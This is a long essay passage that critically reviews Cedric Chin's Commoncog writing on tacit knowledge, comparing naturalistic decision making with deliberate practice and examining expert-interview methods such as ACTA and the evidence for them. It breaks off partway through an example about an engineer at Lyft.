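# Cedric Chin's essays on tacit knowledge and how to learn from experts

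## What Chin means by tacit knowledge

Cedric Chin is a writer who publishes Commoncog, a website on business and expertise for people who run companies or invest in them. Many of his examples come from his own jobs. In *Bootstrapping to Millions in Singapore's Point of Sale Market*, Chin recounts helping his boss take a company from nothing to S$4.5 million in annual revenue between late 2014 and the end of 2017. Chin ran things from Saigon while his boss looked for opportunities in Singapore. According to Wisepreneurs' guest profile *Cedric Chin*, the company was EPOS, and Chin went on to a marketing job at Holistics, a business software firm.

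In 2020 Chin began a series of eight essays on tacit knowledge on the blog then called Commonplace. *Cedric Chin (Commoncog) on Tacit Knowledge and Learning from Experts*, a podcast episode released that November, recommends the series. The Commoncog index page lists the essays in order. The first argues that tacit knowledge exists and matters, the second explains a psychological model of how experts decide, and the third clarifies definitions. The next four cover learning from YouTube, a simplified interview method, building training programmes, and Lia DiBello's research into business expertise. The last is an interview with Stephen Zerfas, who used the psychological model to improve as a software engineer at Lyft.

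Chin argues that much of what a skilled person knows can't be passed on through explanation, so people who want to get good at their work should learn it in other ways. He thinks the best guide is Naturalistic Decision Making (NDM), the branch of psychology that studies how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions. He rates it above research on deliberate practice, K. Anders Ericsson's term for training with designed exercises and feedback in a field with established teaching methods. His argument depends on the term "tacit knowledge", which he uses more loosely than his definition suggests.

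### A bicycle and a software design

The first essay, Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice*, defines tacit knowledge as "knowledge that cannot be captured through words alone". The term comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, but Chin takes little else from him.

His first example is riding a bicycle. Chin taught himself by accident as a child, then taught his sisters, a cousin and a nervous kid from the neighbourhood. He picked a bike much too small for the learner, so that both feet could easily reach the ground. The learner pushed off, rolled a short way with feet just above the ground, put them down and did it again, pushing harder and gliding longer each time. Chin told them to pedal only once they could roll for tens of seconds and had felt what balancing is like. Each of them was riding in about an hour.

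Chin contrasts this with "transmissionism", the belief that a good enough explanation, broken into small enough pieces, will produce the skill. His teaching method can still be put into words, and he wrote it down in five steps that a parent could follow. But the steps don't explain how to balance, which the learner has to work out while rolling.

The second example is closer to the work Chin's readers do. Hieu, the technical lead at Chin's previous job, could sit in on a meeting about what a client wanted and within minutes sketch the simplest program that would do it. The team often ended up building that design, and it could usually accommodate the client's later changes. Chin always had to redo some part of his own designs, so over the years he repeatedly asked Hieu how he did it.

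Hieu would say to build the program around any external API (a connection to somebody else's software), because the risk is there. When Chin asked why he hadn't worried about the calendar API, Hieu said he had used it before and thought it was easy. Chin asked if the rule was to do the core layer first, and Hieu said yes, the most dangerous parts first. But the team had never worked with the inventory API, and Hieu wasn't worried about that one either. He explained that it was less important for now and the client might change it. Each answer was sensible, but each follow-up question revealed a condition that the previous answer had left out. Chin eventually stopped asking questions and learned by designing software himself and asking Hieu for feedback.

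Chin generalises from this that when somebody explains a skill through a long list of caveats, the skill is probably tacit. He reasons that an expert balances a dozen or more considerations at once but can only describe them in sequence, as a rule and then its exceptions, and the listener still can't tell which exception governs the next case. Chin quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande on removing an appendix. Gawande describes the standard operation in a few sentences, then adds the complications: patients with scars from earlier surgery, an appendix that infection has stuck to everything around it, and an appendix that turns out not to be the problem.

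This test is useful but rough. Tax law is also full of exceptions, and all of it is written down, so a long list of caveats shows that a subject is complicated, not that it can't be put into words. Hieu's case is more convincing because his list never seemed to end, and because he reached his answer far too fast to have been going through a list. Chin also already knew that Hieu was good, since his designs held up. The same exceptions from a muddled colleague would not have been evidence of tacit knowledge.

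### Collins's three kinds

In Commoncog's *Copying Better*, the second essay, Chin admits that his loose definition invites "all sorts of confusion and pedantry" and says he is really interested in expert intuition, the fast and accurate judgement that a skilled person can exercise but struggles to explain. Readers kept arguing anyway, so in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* he turned to the sociologist Harry Collins, who sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from being explicit.

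Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people relate to one another. Those who have it may want to keep it secret, teach badly, or not realise that some detail matters, or it may take too long to spell out. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in hitting a tennis backhand or balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people absorb it by living in it. A cyclist needs it to catch a driver's eye at a junction, which works differently in Amsterdam and Delhi. Chin's own example is Toyota. Rivals read the published account of its production system and hired away its experts but still couldn't reproduce it, while new Toyota employees picked it up quickly.

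Collins doubts that a machine could adjust to foreign traffic as a motorist does on arriving abroad, but Chin disagrees that such knowledge is out of reach for AI. 青山 (2026) reports in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* that the driverless-taxi company Waymo has been adapting its system to Tokyo since 2025. It does this through routine tests with a safety driver aboard, which is much slower than a tourist picking up the local habits.

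The best evidence for relational tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study Collins made long before he had a name for this kind of knowledge. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins traced seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it.

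Collins found several reasons. Some scientists held things back from competitors; one said he always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Other details, such as the inductance of a transformer in one laboratory's working model, went unmentioned because nobody thought they mattered. Some of the advice was also misleading. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found this impossible, but another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

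Anyone who knew to use banister rail, and knew that it mattered, could have said so. Most of these obstacles are of that sort, which is why Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2011), describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason" and says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. But the source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so nobody knew some of what a visitor needed. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, a later piece by Collins and Evans, also stresses the bodily skill that scientists need to build and handle equipment.

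### Hard to say, or impossible?

Chin classes expert judgement as relational knowledge, of the sort that takes great effort to spell out. But Collins thinks people can make relational knowledge explicit, at least a bit at a time, and somatic knowledge too, in principle. Both of Chin's examples, the bicycle and Hieu, therefore fall into categories where the "cannot" in his definition doesn't strictly hold. Collins thinks only collective knowledge can't be made explicit, and even there he writes "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow.

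One possible response is that Chin misclassified his subject. When a reviewer gave the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that the three kinds nearly always occur together. His own example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable is collective knowledge. Hieu's hunch that the client might change the inventory feature seems similar, because it depends on knowing how clients behave. If so, part of expert judgement is harder to put into words than Chin's classification implies. Chin doesn't make this argument, though he does say that many activities involve all three kinds.

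Chin relies on history instead. According to the first Commoncog essay, organisations including the US military paid for studies of expert systems in the 1970s. These programs were meant to assist or replace specialists by following their rules. Gary Klein, later a pioneer of naturalistic decision making (NDM), worked on one such project shortly after the Yom Kippur war, entering Israeli aircraft maintenance logs into an American database. He could fill in about 80 per cent of the forms by formula. For the rest, where an entry was blank or wrong, he had to interview maintenance officers.

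The officers worked out the path the damage must have taken through the aircraft from its size and from how soon the plane flew again. The repair would have taken a week or two if the damage had cut certain lines, but the plane was flying two days later, so they concluded that those lines were intact. Klein's report set out the part of their reasoning he could reduce to a formula and added a collection of such incidents. The Air Force concluded that it could not build a system to replace the officers and would have to keep paying them.

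The story rests on Klein's recollection in a podcast decades later, and it doesn't fully support the definition. The officers explained their reasoning clearly once Klein asked about a particular plane. The project failed because it required writing down in advance a rule for every gap in every log. Chin allows for this in his own summary of the history, where he says that people can make such knowledge explicit in principle but that it is very difficult in practice. He credits the fighter pilot John Boyd with turning dogfighting, which pilots had considered an art, into an explicit manual after a couple of years of teaching and a full year of writing.

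Some willing experts have experience so deep, peculiar or broad that the usual interview methods don't work well on them, according to a Commoncog forum reader's summary of a 2015 paper by Brian Moon, Holly Baxter and Klein. When brainwane (2021) introduced the series to the forum MetaFilter in *What is the experience giving you?*, a commenter named kristi, who builds websites, suggested a softer wording than "very difficult", which was that explaining costs more than the person asking chooses to spend. Her clients could have step-by-step instructions whenever they liked, but mostly they just wanted the site fixed.

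### Acting as if

Chin accepts nearly all of this but considers it unimportant. "We should act as if tacit knowledge were a fact," he writes, because a learner who does so will look for ways to acquire the skill instead of waiting for somebody to explain it. He calls it a pedantic exercise to argue that tacit knowledge doesn't exist because all of it can in principle become explicit.

He gives two reasons in the second Commoncog essay. The first is that few fields have someone like Boyd, or a researcher trained to interview experts. The second is that an accurate explanation may not give the listener the skill, which would be a problem even if such people were common. Physicists can describe cycling in equations, and these may help an engineer build a robot that rides a bicycle, but children don't learn to ride from equations. Similarly, a programmer might explain her judgement correctly,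 including the caveats, without making her listener any better at programming.

This second reason saves the definition only by changing the meaning of "capture" from recording knowledge in words to passing it on through them. Chin himself admits that the definition is too strong for much expert judgement if "capture" means recording. The definition holds if the word means passing knowledge on, but it then covers much more than expertise. Collins pointed out in 1974 that even solving an equation depends on unspoken knowledge of how to use the letter x, which no list of rules fully supplies. Being tacit is then a matter of degree, and a learner wants to know how much an explanation helps with a particular skill.

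For cycling, the answer is close to nothing. Chin has less evidence for software design. He draws on his own conversations with Hieu, in which he improvised the questions, and a similar one with a senior engineer during an internship. A programmer who writes the blog RedGreenCode places software about halfway between riding a bike and studying philosophy, and argues that in most cases it is worth at least trying to make tacit knowledge explicit. Chin's own approach is fairly similar. He advises readers to ask experts what they noticed, what they expected to happen next and what they were trying to achieve, and he says the hints they get will be marginally better than copying blindly.

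## Whether tacit knowledge matters more than deliberate practice

The title of Chin's first essay, *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice*, ranks a kind of knowledge above a way of training. This is an odd comparison, because training can produce tacit knowledge. A concert pianist has plenty of it and got much of it from lessons and exercises. The argument inside the essay is narrower and concerns where a programmer or a manager should look for help in getting better. It runs roughly like this:

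1. Deliberate practice, in Ericsson's strict sense, needs a field with established teaching methods.
2. Programming, design, business, investing and writing mostly lack such methods.
3. Much of the skill in these fields is tacit.
4. NDM researchers study how people can acquire that sort of skill.
5. So people in these fields will get more from NDM than from research on deliberate practice.

None of this is a reason for violinists to abandon deliberate practice, since their field has well-developed training methods. In late 2021 Chin, posting as shadowsun7 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, called both approaches "legitimate" and said only that NDM is more tractable where training methods are underdeveloped. He thought this was true of most skills people need in their careers.

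In the first Commoncog essay, Chin reasons that the most useful tools for acquiring skill will come from the fields that study tacit knowledge. But researchers can study something for decades without finding a good way to teach it, so he also needs evidence, beyond the list, that training based on naturalistic decision making (NDM) works. On Hacker News, he recommended interviewing experts, turning what they know into a library of simulated cases, sorting the cases by difficulty and training on them. He told readers not to bother with deliberate practice because developing its teaching methods takes too long.

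### What Ericsson counts as deliberate practice

Chin has Ericsson's definition right. *Peak* (2016), a popular book by Ericsson and Robert Pool, defines purposeful practice as working towards a specific goal with full attention and feedback, on things slightly too hard to be comfortable. Deliberate practice also requires a field developed enough that its best performers are clearly better than beginners, and a teacher who can set exercises that build particular abilities. Ericsson and Pool say many ordinary jobs, including business manager, engineer and consultant, don't qualify because they lack objective criteria for superior performance.

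The book still advises people in those jobs to find the best performers, work out what they do differently and design training around it. Chin calls this "a cop-out" because Ericsson hadn't studied practice outside fields like music and chess. His complaint about the evidence is fair, but the advice is close to his own method of interviewing experts and building exercises from what they know.

In Commoncog's *An Expertise Acceleration Experiment in Judo* (2023), Chin's favourite example of a skill without teaching methods is office politics. Some people clearly have better political instincts than others, but he sees no coach to hire and no known sub-skills to practise safely. People learn it by trial and error, observation and osmosis.

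An executive coach replied on the Commoncog forum that Chin was too dismissive of purposeful practice. Clients who want more "executive presence" often start by saying that other people are naturally good at it. The coach asks what those people do, and the clients name behaviours such as speaking concisely or projecting their voice, which they can then practise. The coach reported large improvements within weeks or months. These results are self-reported by someone who sells coaching, and presence may be easier to break down than knowing whom to trust in a reorganisation. Even so, many ways of practising fall between Ericsson's strict standard and learning by osmosis.

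### Hours of practice and performance

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), by Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald, is a meta-analysis of 88 studies on how practice relates to performance. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance between people in games such as chess, about a fifth in music and sport, around 5 per cent in education, and about 1 per cent or less in the professions.

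That last figure is weak evidence for Chin's view, because the meta-analysis did not compare practice with NDM training. It also measured differences between people, which are a poor guide to how much a method helps. If every trainee at a firm did the same hundred hours of drills, all of them might improve greatly, but practice would explain none of the differences between them. A manager's performance is also harder to score than a chess player's, and noisy scores push a correlation towards zero.

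Ericsson objected that Macnamara's team had counted many activities as deliberate practice that didn't meet his definition. This matters most in the professions, where few people practise in his sense. *Knowledge work rarely involves deliberate practice*, a note on Andy Matuschak's website, compares office workers to a footballer who tries to get fit only by playing matches. Office workers spend their days doing the job and seldom work on the skills they lack. A weak correlation between practice and performance among people who hardly practise is therefore poor evidence about how much deliberate practice would help them.

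### Basics first

In *Critique of Article*, Justin Skycak, who helps build an automated system for teaching maths, accepts that tacit knowledge exists but thinks beginners shouldn't focus on it. He pictures a field as a tree with a narrow trunk of basic skills that a teacher can list. Higher up, the combinations and contexts become so numerous that listing them all is very hard.

His team ran into this problem when planning courses for the SAT, an American university entrance test, and for maths competitions. They could list enough topics to get students to a decent level, but after that students had to work through many varied problems. Skycak argues that learners should first learn what can be taught explicitly, then switch to this kind of practice when that runs out. He compares this to learning a language, where adults do better if they learn some words and grammar before trying full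 immersion.

He also thinks many teachers switch too early, because listing basic skills is tedious and parents and administrators will accept less. Learners also pick up a good deal of tacit knowledge along the way. Students, for example, get much of their feel for algebra while struggling with calculus.

Chin has a decent answer to part of this, which is that maths and languages have long-established teaching and so fall outside his argument. When a forum reader asked about improving a second language, Chin recommended looking up existing best practice. He added that military and intelligence agencies had already spent so much on language training that there was probably little room left to speed it up. Chin also already knew how to program when he learned software design from Hieu. But Skycak accepts that the tree is short in some fields and insists that there is still one to climb. Their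 actual disagreement is about how far explicit teaching can take someone in a field like software design, and neither offers a measurement of that.

In a critique of another of Chin's essays, Skycak agrees that strict deliberate practice is impossible without a structured curriculum and timely feedback. He calls it a Platonic ideal that learners in fields that lack these should approximate. But the closest approximation isn't always the best way to learn. Someone with two free hours a week and no coach might learn more by watching a skilled colleague than by inventing exercises alone.

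Skycak also says that accumulated deliberate practice is the biggest single factor in the differences among elite performers. This is doubtful, at least in sport. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (2016), by Macnamara, David Moreau and Hambrick, found that deliberate practice accounted for 18 per cent of the differences in performance overall but only about 1 per cent among elite athletes. Part of the reason may be that elite athletes have all practised a great deal.

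### Four months of judo

Chin had accepted that he would never experience real deliberate practice during his working life. Then in October 2022 a judo coach he knew invited him to Kuala Lumpur to train for the Malaysian national championships the following March. The coach had placed 13th in his weight category at the 1993 World Championships. Chin was in his early thirties, had a green belt and hadn't competed since he was a teenager. The experiment would let him try deliberate practice, but it didn't test NDM methods and there was nobody to compare him with.

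He moved on 1 November and trained for about 116 days, with five hours every weekday, two to three hours of competition training on Saturdays and a light class on Sundays. A judo player can win by throwing the opponent, pinning him, making him submit or getting him to incur three penalties. Most Malaysian competitors concentrate on throws, which can take years to learn, so the coach built a plan around gripping and groundwork. Western training centres had drills for these that weren't well known in Malaysia.

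Chin had separate drills for the four steps of a ground attack in judo: getting his opponent down legally, reaching a dominant position, keeping him there, and finishing with a pin, choke or armlock. When an attack failed in sparring, he or the coach could see from the video which step had gone wrong. Other drills simulated awkward moments in a match, such as having 30 seconds left with no score and two penalties against him. The coach mostly ignored a traditional exercise in which players enter a throw again and again without finishing it, because that never happens in a match.

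The value of the small drills counts slightly against Chin's side of the argument. In the Hacker News thread, shadowsun7 singled out the claim in the NDM training book *Accelerated Expertise* that splitting concepts into small pieces hinders rapid training, and called it both central and controversial. In judo, the small pieces made it much easier for Chin to see his mistakes, but a takedown is not a concept, so the comparison is limited.

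The training went badly for the first two months. Chin often lost to smaller and lighter people, and by early December he was writing in his log about quitting. Later that month a training partner accidentally hit him in the face, chipping a tooth and giving him a concussion. The coach then realised that he had neglected Chin's mental state, and in late January he began working on it, starting with body language. Chin later reckoned that he had got only a month and a half of proper training.

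In Chin's first match at the championships, his opponent's fingernail gashed him above the left eye, and a medic taped the eye shut. The match lasted 11 minutes on the clock. Chin became too tired to turn his opponent over on the ground, so he switched to drawing penalties, as he had practised, and won. He lost his next two matches within seconds.

In Commoncog's *Mental Strength in Judo, Mental Strength in Life* (2023), Chin judges that the training built his skill clearly faster than recreational training a few times a week or the training of his youth, but that he didn't benefit as much as he could have. Five days before the competition, his coach had told him that he had learned all the technique he needed in the first two months but wasn't willing to apply it. The experiment also can't separate the quality of the drills from the number of hours, since almost anyone who trained for five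 hours a day under a former international competitor would improve.

### How hard it is to invent a drill

Before the competition, Chin still thought that drills were hard to come by, at least for a novice. His friend Lesley, who once coached Singapore's women's ultimate frisbee team, had players throw a disc 100 times in three minutes. The drill packs a lot of practice into a short time, and the players make their mistakes at match speed. Chin hadn't seen any of these benefits until she explained them, and he doubted that he could have invented the drill. His judo coach told him that new drills are relatively easy to invent for someone with deep experience of the skill, who only has to ask what players will need to do in a real match.

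After the championships, Chin came to agree with the coach's view. He now said that developing teaching methods takes a thoughtful coach and a lot of time, but "really isn't that complex", as he put it on the forum page for Commoncog's *Creating New Drills for Deliberate Practice*. He said that the executive coach who had defended purposeful practice was a big influence on him, and that a few other executive coaches he had asked did very similar things with their clients without calling it deliberate practice.

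This undercuts the case he made in 2020 and 2021. If a good coach can work out the sub-skills of executive presence and set exercises for them, people in a field with no tradition of teaching can still do something very like deliberate practice. Ericsson's strict definition would exclude it, but learners have no reason to care. They need somebody who understands the skill and has time to design the training.

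Most of Chin's readers don't have such a person, so his practical advice could still be right for them. But the reason would then be expense, and NDM training is also expensive because somebody has to interview the experts and write the cases. The two approaches also overlap more than he suggests. A coach who doesn't know what to drill could find out by interviewing experts, and the judo drill with 30 seconds left is already a simulated case.

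### A stronger claim in 2026

Chin has since moved to a different argument. Commoncog's *Why Tactical Decision Games Work*, published in August 2026, holds that the highest form of expertise is adaptive expertise, the ability to handle situations nobody has seen before. Chin says deliberate practice doesn't build this ability and that, as some evidence suggests, such practice may make people worse at adapting. He thinks that in fields where conditions keep changing, deliberate practice speeds up learning only as far as journeyman level.

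If this is true, it doesn't matter whether a coach can invent drills for office politics, because the learner should be doing something else. But Chin cites no study in the essay that shows this, and he promises a longer piece on the subject. To support the related claim that exercises with varying constraints work better, he cites a New York Times article on a method that top sports teams are adopting. This is weak support, because teams adopt methods for many reasons.

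Chin's own judo results don't settle the question either. In the first match, his plan failed and he adapted by using something he had drilled. In the next two, he was frightened and couldn't adapt.

Jared Peterson is more cautious in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise* (2026). He researches and trains expertise in the NDM tradition, which he says puts more emphasis on decisions and adapting to new circumstances, and less on repetition and motor skills. He adds that other researchers may disagree and that the science isn't completely settled. Because the aims differ so much, the choice of test could decide which approach looks better. A test of throwing technique would probably favour drills, while a test full of surprises might favour NDM.

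Maths would be a good field for testing whether tacit knowledge matters more than deliberate practice. In 2020 Chin named it as one of the few fields where deliberate practice is possible. In 2026 he published *Can Tactical Decision Games Accelerate ... Maths?*, which is listed in Commoncog's *Learning Techniques* index. Tactical decision games are short exercises, developed for the US Marine Corps, that describe a situation and have the learner decide what to do. Asking whether they could help with maths goes beyond his 2020 argument.

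Maths also has well-developed courses to compare decision games with, and examiners largely agree on which answers are right. A researcher could teach one group through structured exercises and a similar group through decision games for the same number of hours, then test both on familiar and unfamiliar problems. No study appears to have compared deliberate practice and NDM training in this way, in maths or any other field, and neither Chin nor Skycak cites one.

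## Extracting expert judgement through interviews

Before NDM researchers write exercises, they use cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of methods, mainly interviews, to find out what skilled people notice, expect and decide. If an interviewer just asks "how did you do that?", the expert may well reply that it felt right. So the researchers ask more specific questions, based on a model of how experts decide.

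### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his collaborators developed the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model to describe what experienced people do in real conditions. As Commoncog presents it, an expert matches the current situation to a prototype, a remembered type of situation. Four things then come to mind together:

- Cues, or what to pay attention to. A practised driver turning a corner checks the side mirrors and ignores most of the dashboard.
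- Expectancies, or what will probably happen next. A firefighter may see at once where a fire is likely to spread.
- Goals, or what matters most right now. A Marine squad leader under fire has to rank keeping people alive, getting to better cover and completing the mission.
- An action, which the expert takes straight away if the situation is typical.

If events don't go as expected, the expert realises that the prototype was wrong and looks for a better one. A firefighter might step back to look for other signs of smoke. When the situation isn't typical, the expert imagines carrying out an action step by step, drops it if it would fail, and imagines another. The expert takes the first action that is good enough, without comparing several. If no actions are left to try, the expert reassesses the situation.

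Chin says the recognition happens in implicit memory, as when people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. This is why experts find it hard to explain.

Klein says people are more likely to compare options when they have to justify a choice to a boss, satisfy several parties, find the very best answer or solve a computationally complex problem, such as choosing an investment portfolio. This matters for Chin because many of his readers are investors. Questions based on the RPD model may reveal little if a fund manager used a spreadsheet to make the decision.

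Chin derives four questions from the model:

1. What did you notice first?
2. What did you expect to happen next?
3. What were your priorities?
4. What courses of action came to mind?

The interviewer works out the order of events in a difficult case from the expert's past, then asks the expert about it. A particular case is easier to talk about than the kind of general rules Chin wanted from Hieu, as Klein had found with the aircraft maintenance officers.

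### What nurses notice

Chin's main example of what these interviews can uncover is a 1993 study by Beth Crandall, an NDM researcher. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a premature baby had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, well before other nurses or doctors could. They attributed this to intuition and experience. Crandall interviewed them and worked out which signs they were responding to, several of which were not yet in the medical literature.

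The hospital group wanted a presentation for its new nurses, so Crandall put the signs into stories in which a nurse notices something about a baby, checks the chart, and notices something else. Chin thinks the stories were the key because they give listeners something closer to a prototype than a list would. That is plausible, but he doesn't report whether nurses who heard the stories caught sepsis earlier, or whether a plain list would have worked as well.

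*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes a similar project on another disease, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel dies. Its early signs are subtle, and nurses can easily mistake them for signs of an immature digestive system. The interviewers used the Critical Decision Method (CDM), a demanding CTA interview that reconstructs an incident from the expert's past. They spoke to 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts, and to five with one to three years in neonatal intensive care.

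Each session lasted an hour and a half to two hours. The nurse recalled a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers drew up a timeline, then went through it asking what the nurse had thought and suspected at each point. Afterwards they asked for a case in which the nurse's hunch had been wrong, and another in which the nurse had missed the early signs. In the transcripts they found 117 points where a nurse's assessment had changed, and they compared the signs nurses mentioned at different levels of concern.

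Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late, but the interviews put them in order. One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly, made experienced nurses look for more. If they saw two or more of these together with signs of infection, they usually alerted a doctor or a senior nurse. If the abdomen was hard or discoloured, they called the doctor immediately.

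All of this fits into a short paragraph, so the interviews put some of the nurses' judgement into words. But one of the infection signs is "look of the baby", which only helps someone who already knows what a sick baby looks like.

The less experienced nurses also used much the same strategies as the experts. Militello suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn them. The study therefore revealed knowledge that the textbooks lacked, but not what makes the best nurses better than the rest.

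### A method for non-researchers

Amateurs would struggle to run a study like this. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes CDM as very hard to learn and extremely time-consuming, so it suits researchers whose clients pay for months of work. Chin also reports that most NDM practitioners think becoming proficient at CTA takes months, if not years.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes one shortcut. The interviewer asks the expert to describe their most recent problem, writes a timeline and has the expert correct it. Then the interviewer goes back over each step, asking what information the expert used and how the case compared with typical ones. Hoffman recommends this mainly for getting to know a field and building rapport.

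Militello and Robert Hutton had already published a fuller alternative in 1998. Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) is a simplified form of CTA for people who aren't trained researchers. Their paper, *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, lists three interview methods, and Chin counts the table that combines their results as a fourth technique.

The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which need difficult judgement or problem-solving. The limit keeps the conversation from becoming too detailed. In Chin's firefighting example, the interviewer would then concentrate on the initial assessment and the searches for victims, and ignore the debriefing.

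Next comes the knowledge audit, which collects examples of expertise from the person's own experience. The interviewer might ask whether the expert has ever:

- walked into the middle of a situation and known how it had developed and where it was going
- noticed something that other people missed
- improvised, or seen a chance to do the job better
- trusted their own judgement when the equipment pointed the other way.

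For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what a less experienced person would get wrong. One fire commander said that during a search, rescuers stop and hold their breath so they can hear victims breathing. Novices hear the fire and their own breathing apparatus, and don't know what sounds to listen for.

Some of this knowledge is easy to state once somebody asks. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who looked towards downtown on foggy mornings and counted the building floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be stuck until after lunch. Such a rule is unlikely to appear in an official procedure, but a new colleague could learn it in a minute.

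In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario, ideally one that already exists for training. It can be on paper, since realism turned out not to matter much. The expert picks out the main events and decisions, and for each one the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, which cues led them to think so and what mistakes a novice might make. Several experts can work through the same scenario, which shows where they disagree. Chin thinks choosing the scenario is the trickiest part of ACTA, and he found no general advice on it in half an hour of searching the NDM literature.

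Finally, the interviewer fills in a cognitive demands table. It usually lists the difficult parts of the job, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use.

Chin tried ACTA on John Cutler, then head of product education at the software company Amplitude, who had helped hundreds of software product teams. In the forum thread for Commoncog's *John Cutler's Product Org Expertise*, Chin says that cleaning up the transcript and listening to the recording again may have taken longer than the call. Another essay in the series covers Lia DiBello's research on what skilled business people have in common. In DiBello's model, they all understand how supply, demand and capital affect one another, so they can work out what a change in one will do to the others.

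### Testing ACTA on graduate students

Chin writes that the years since 1998 have largely proved Militello and Hutton right to trade some power for simplicity, but their own evaluation supports that choice less strongly than he suggests. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) describe the evaluation in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, a report for the US Navy.

They recruited 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve worked on firefighting and 11 on naval electronic warfare, where technicians analyse signals for threats. All attended a two-hour introduction to CTA. Eleven then had a six-hour workshop on ACTA, while the other 12 prepared their own questions.

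Each student led one interview with an expert and observed another. Within a week, they had four hours to fill in a cognitive demands table, write at least 10 learning objectives and revise a training manual. Two researchers judged which table entries concerned thinking skills, and experienced practitioners rated the rest. The ACTA students' work did well, particularly in firefighting:

| Average rating of the ACTA students' work | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
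|---|---|---|
| Table entries about thinking skills | 92% | 94% |
| Information that only experienced people would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Manual changes at least somewhat important | 70% | 93% |
| Learning objectives at least somewhat important | 95% | 83% |
| Manual changes accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Learning objectives accurate | 92% | 54% |

The naval figures are shaky because the two instructors who rated the training materials had served on different types of ship and agreed on the importance of only 34 per cent of the changes to the manual. Militello and colleagues therefore used the ratings of the instructor with more experience at sea. They blame the low accuracy partly on the students' trouble with naval terminology.

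The bigger problem is that the students who wrote their own questions also got high ratings. The ACTA students felt more confident about leading an interview, but the groups differed little otherwise. The researchers point out that the groups were small and that individual students varied a lot. All the students had also learned about the cognitive demands table in the introduction, and some of those without ACTA training may have planned their interviews around it.

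This result is encouraging for amateurs because it suggests that people who know what sort of knowledge to look for can get useful material without the exact ACTA questions. However, the study is too small to show that the two approaches are equally good.

The evaluation also stopped at the training materials, and nobody taught firefighters or naval technicians with them to see whether job performance improved. The researchers didn't measure what ACTA misses either, though they suspect that its results are more superficial than those of CDM. Some Navy instructors thought people learned these skills aboard ship, and feared that writing them down would produce a list of procedures with little relevance to the job.

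### Whether the training works

Other researchers have tested learners directly. A 2013 meta-analysis of studies from various fields found that instruction based on CTA beat instruction designed in other ways by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. But there were fairly few studies, and the effect's size depended heavily on the CTA method and the setting.

*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs et al., 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants in total. Surgical trainees whose training was based on cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure than those trained conventionally, and 2.06 higher on technical performance. Each of these averages comes from only four trials. The reviewers also had some concern about bias, partly because the trials' original plans weren't available to check. Only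 one study reported results for patients, and it was probably too small to detect a difference in complications.

Even with these weaknesses, this is much better evidence than the ACTA evaluation, because it concerns what learners could do afterwards. But it partly conflicts with Chin's scepticism about explanation. The courses, software and phone apps in these studies mostly explained an operation's steps and decision points more completely. If trainees improved because of that, experts had been leaving out things that could help a learner once put into words.

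Medical students gained no clear benefit in two of the studies. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners may need some surgical knowledge before they can use this material, which fits Skycak's argument for teaching the basics first. These results come from formal training programmes, where researchers usually interviewed several experts and got them to agree on the content. They therefore provide little evidence about how much a programmer would learn by informally questioning a colleague.

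### Zerfas at Lyft

For that kind of informal use, Chin relies mostly on personal experience. In 2020 he wrote that nearly every NDM method he had tried had led to improvements. But in Commoncog's *Tacit Expertise Extraction, Software Engineering Edition*, he admits he never rigorously tested the four questions. Stephen Zerfas used them at the ride-hailing company Lyft after reading Chin's series in 2020, and told Chin about it in February 2024.

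Zerfas came to software through a coding bootcamp, and his colleagues each had over 10 years more experience than him. They answered his questions without explaining their reasoning, so he couldn't solve the next problem alone. He used to ask "why" repeatedly, which sometimes worked but sometimes sounded like idle curiosity. After reading Chin, he asked about cues, expectations and alternative actions, and seldom needed to ask about priorities.

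Chin's main example is an error he hit while rebuilding a Python package for a different type of processor. The error message, which included "-v", looked like gibberish to him. A colleague guessed that the developers had forgotten a "-v" command early on and added it recently, which had made some software versions inconsistent. The colleague predicted a one-line fix and said the changelog, the project's list of past changes, would show where.

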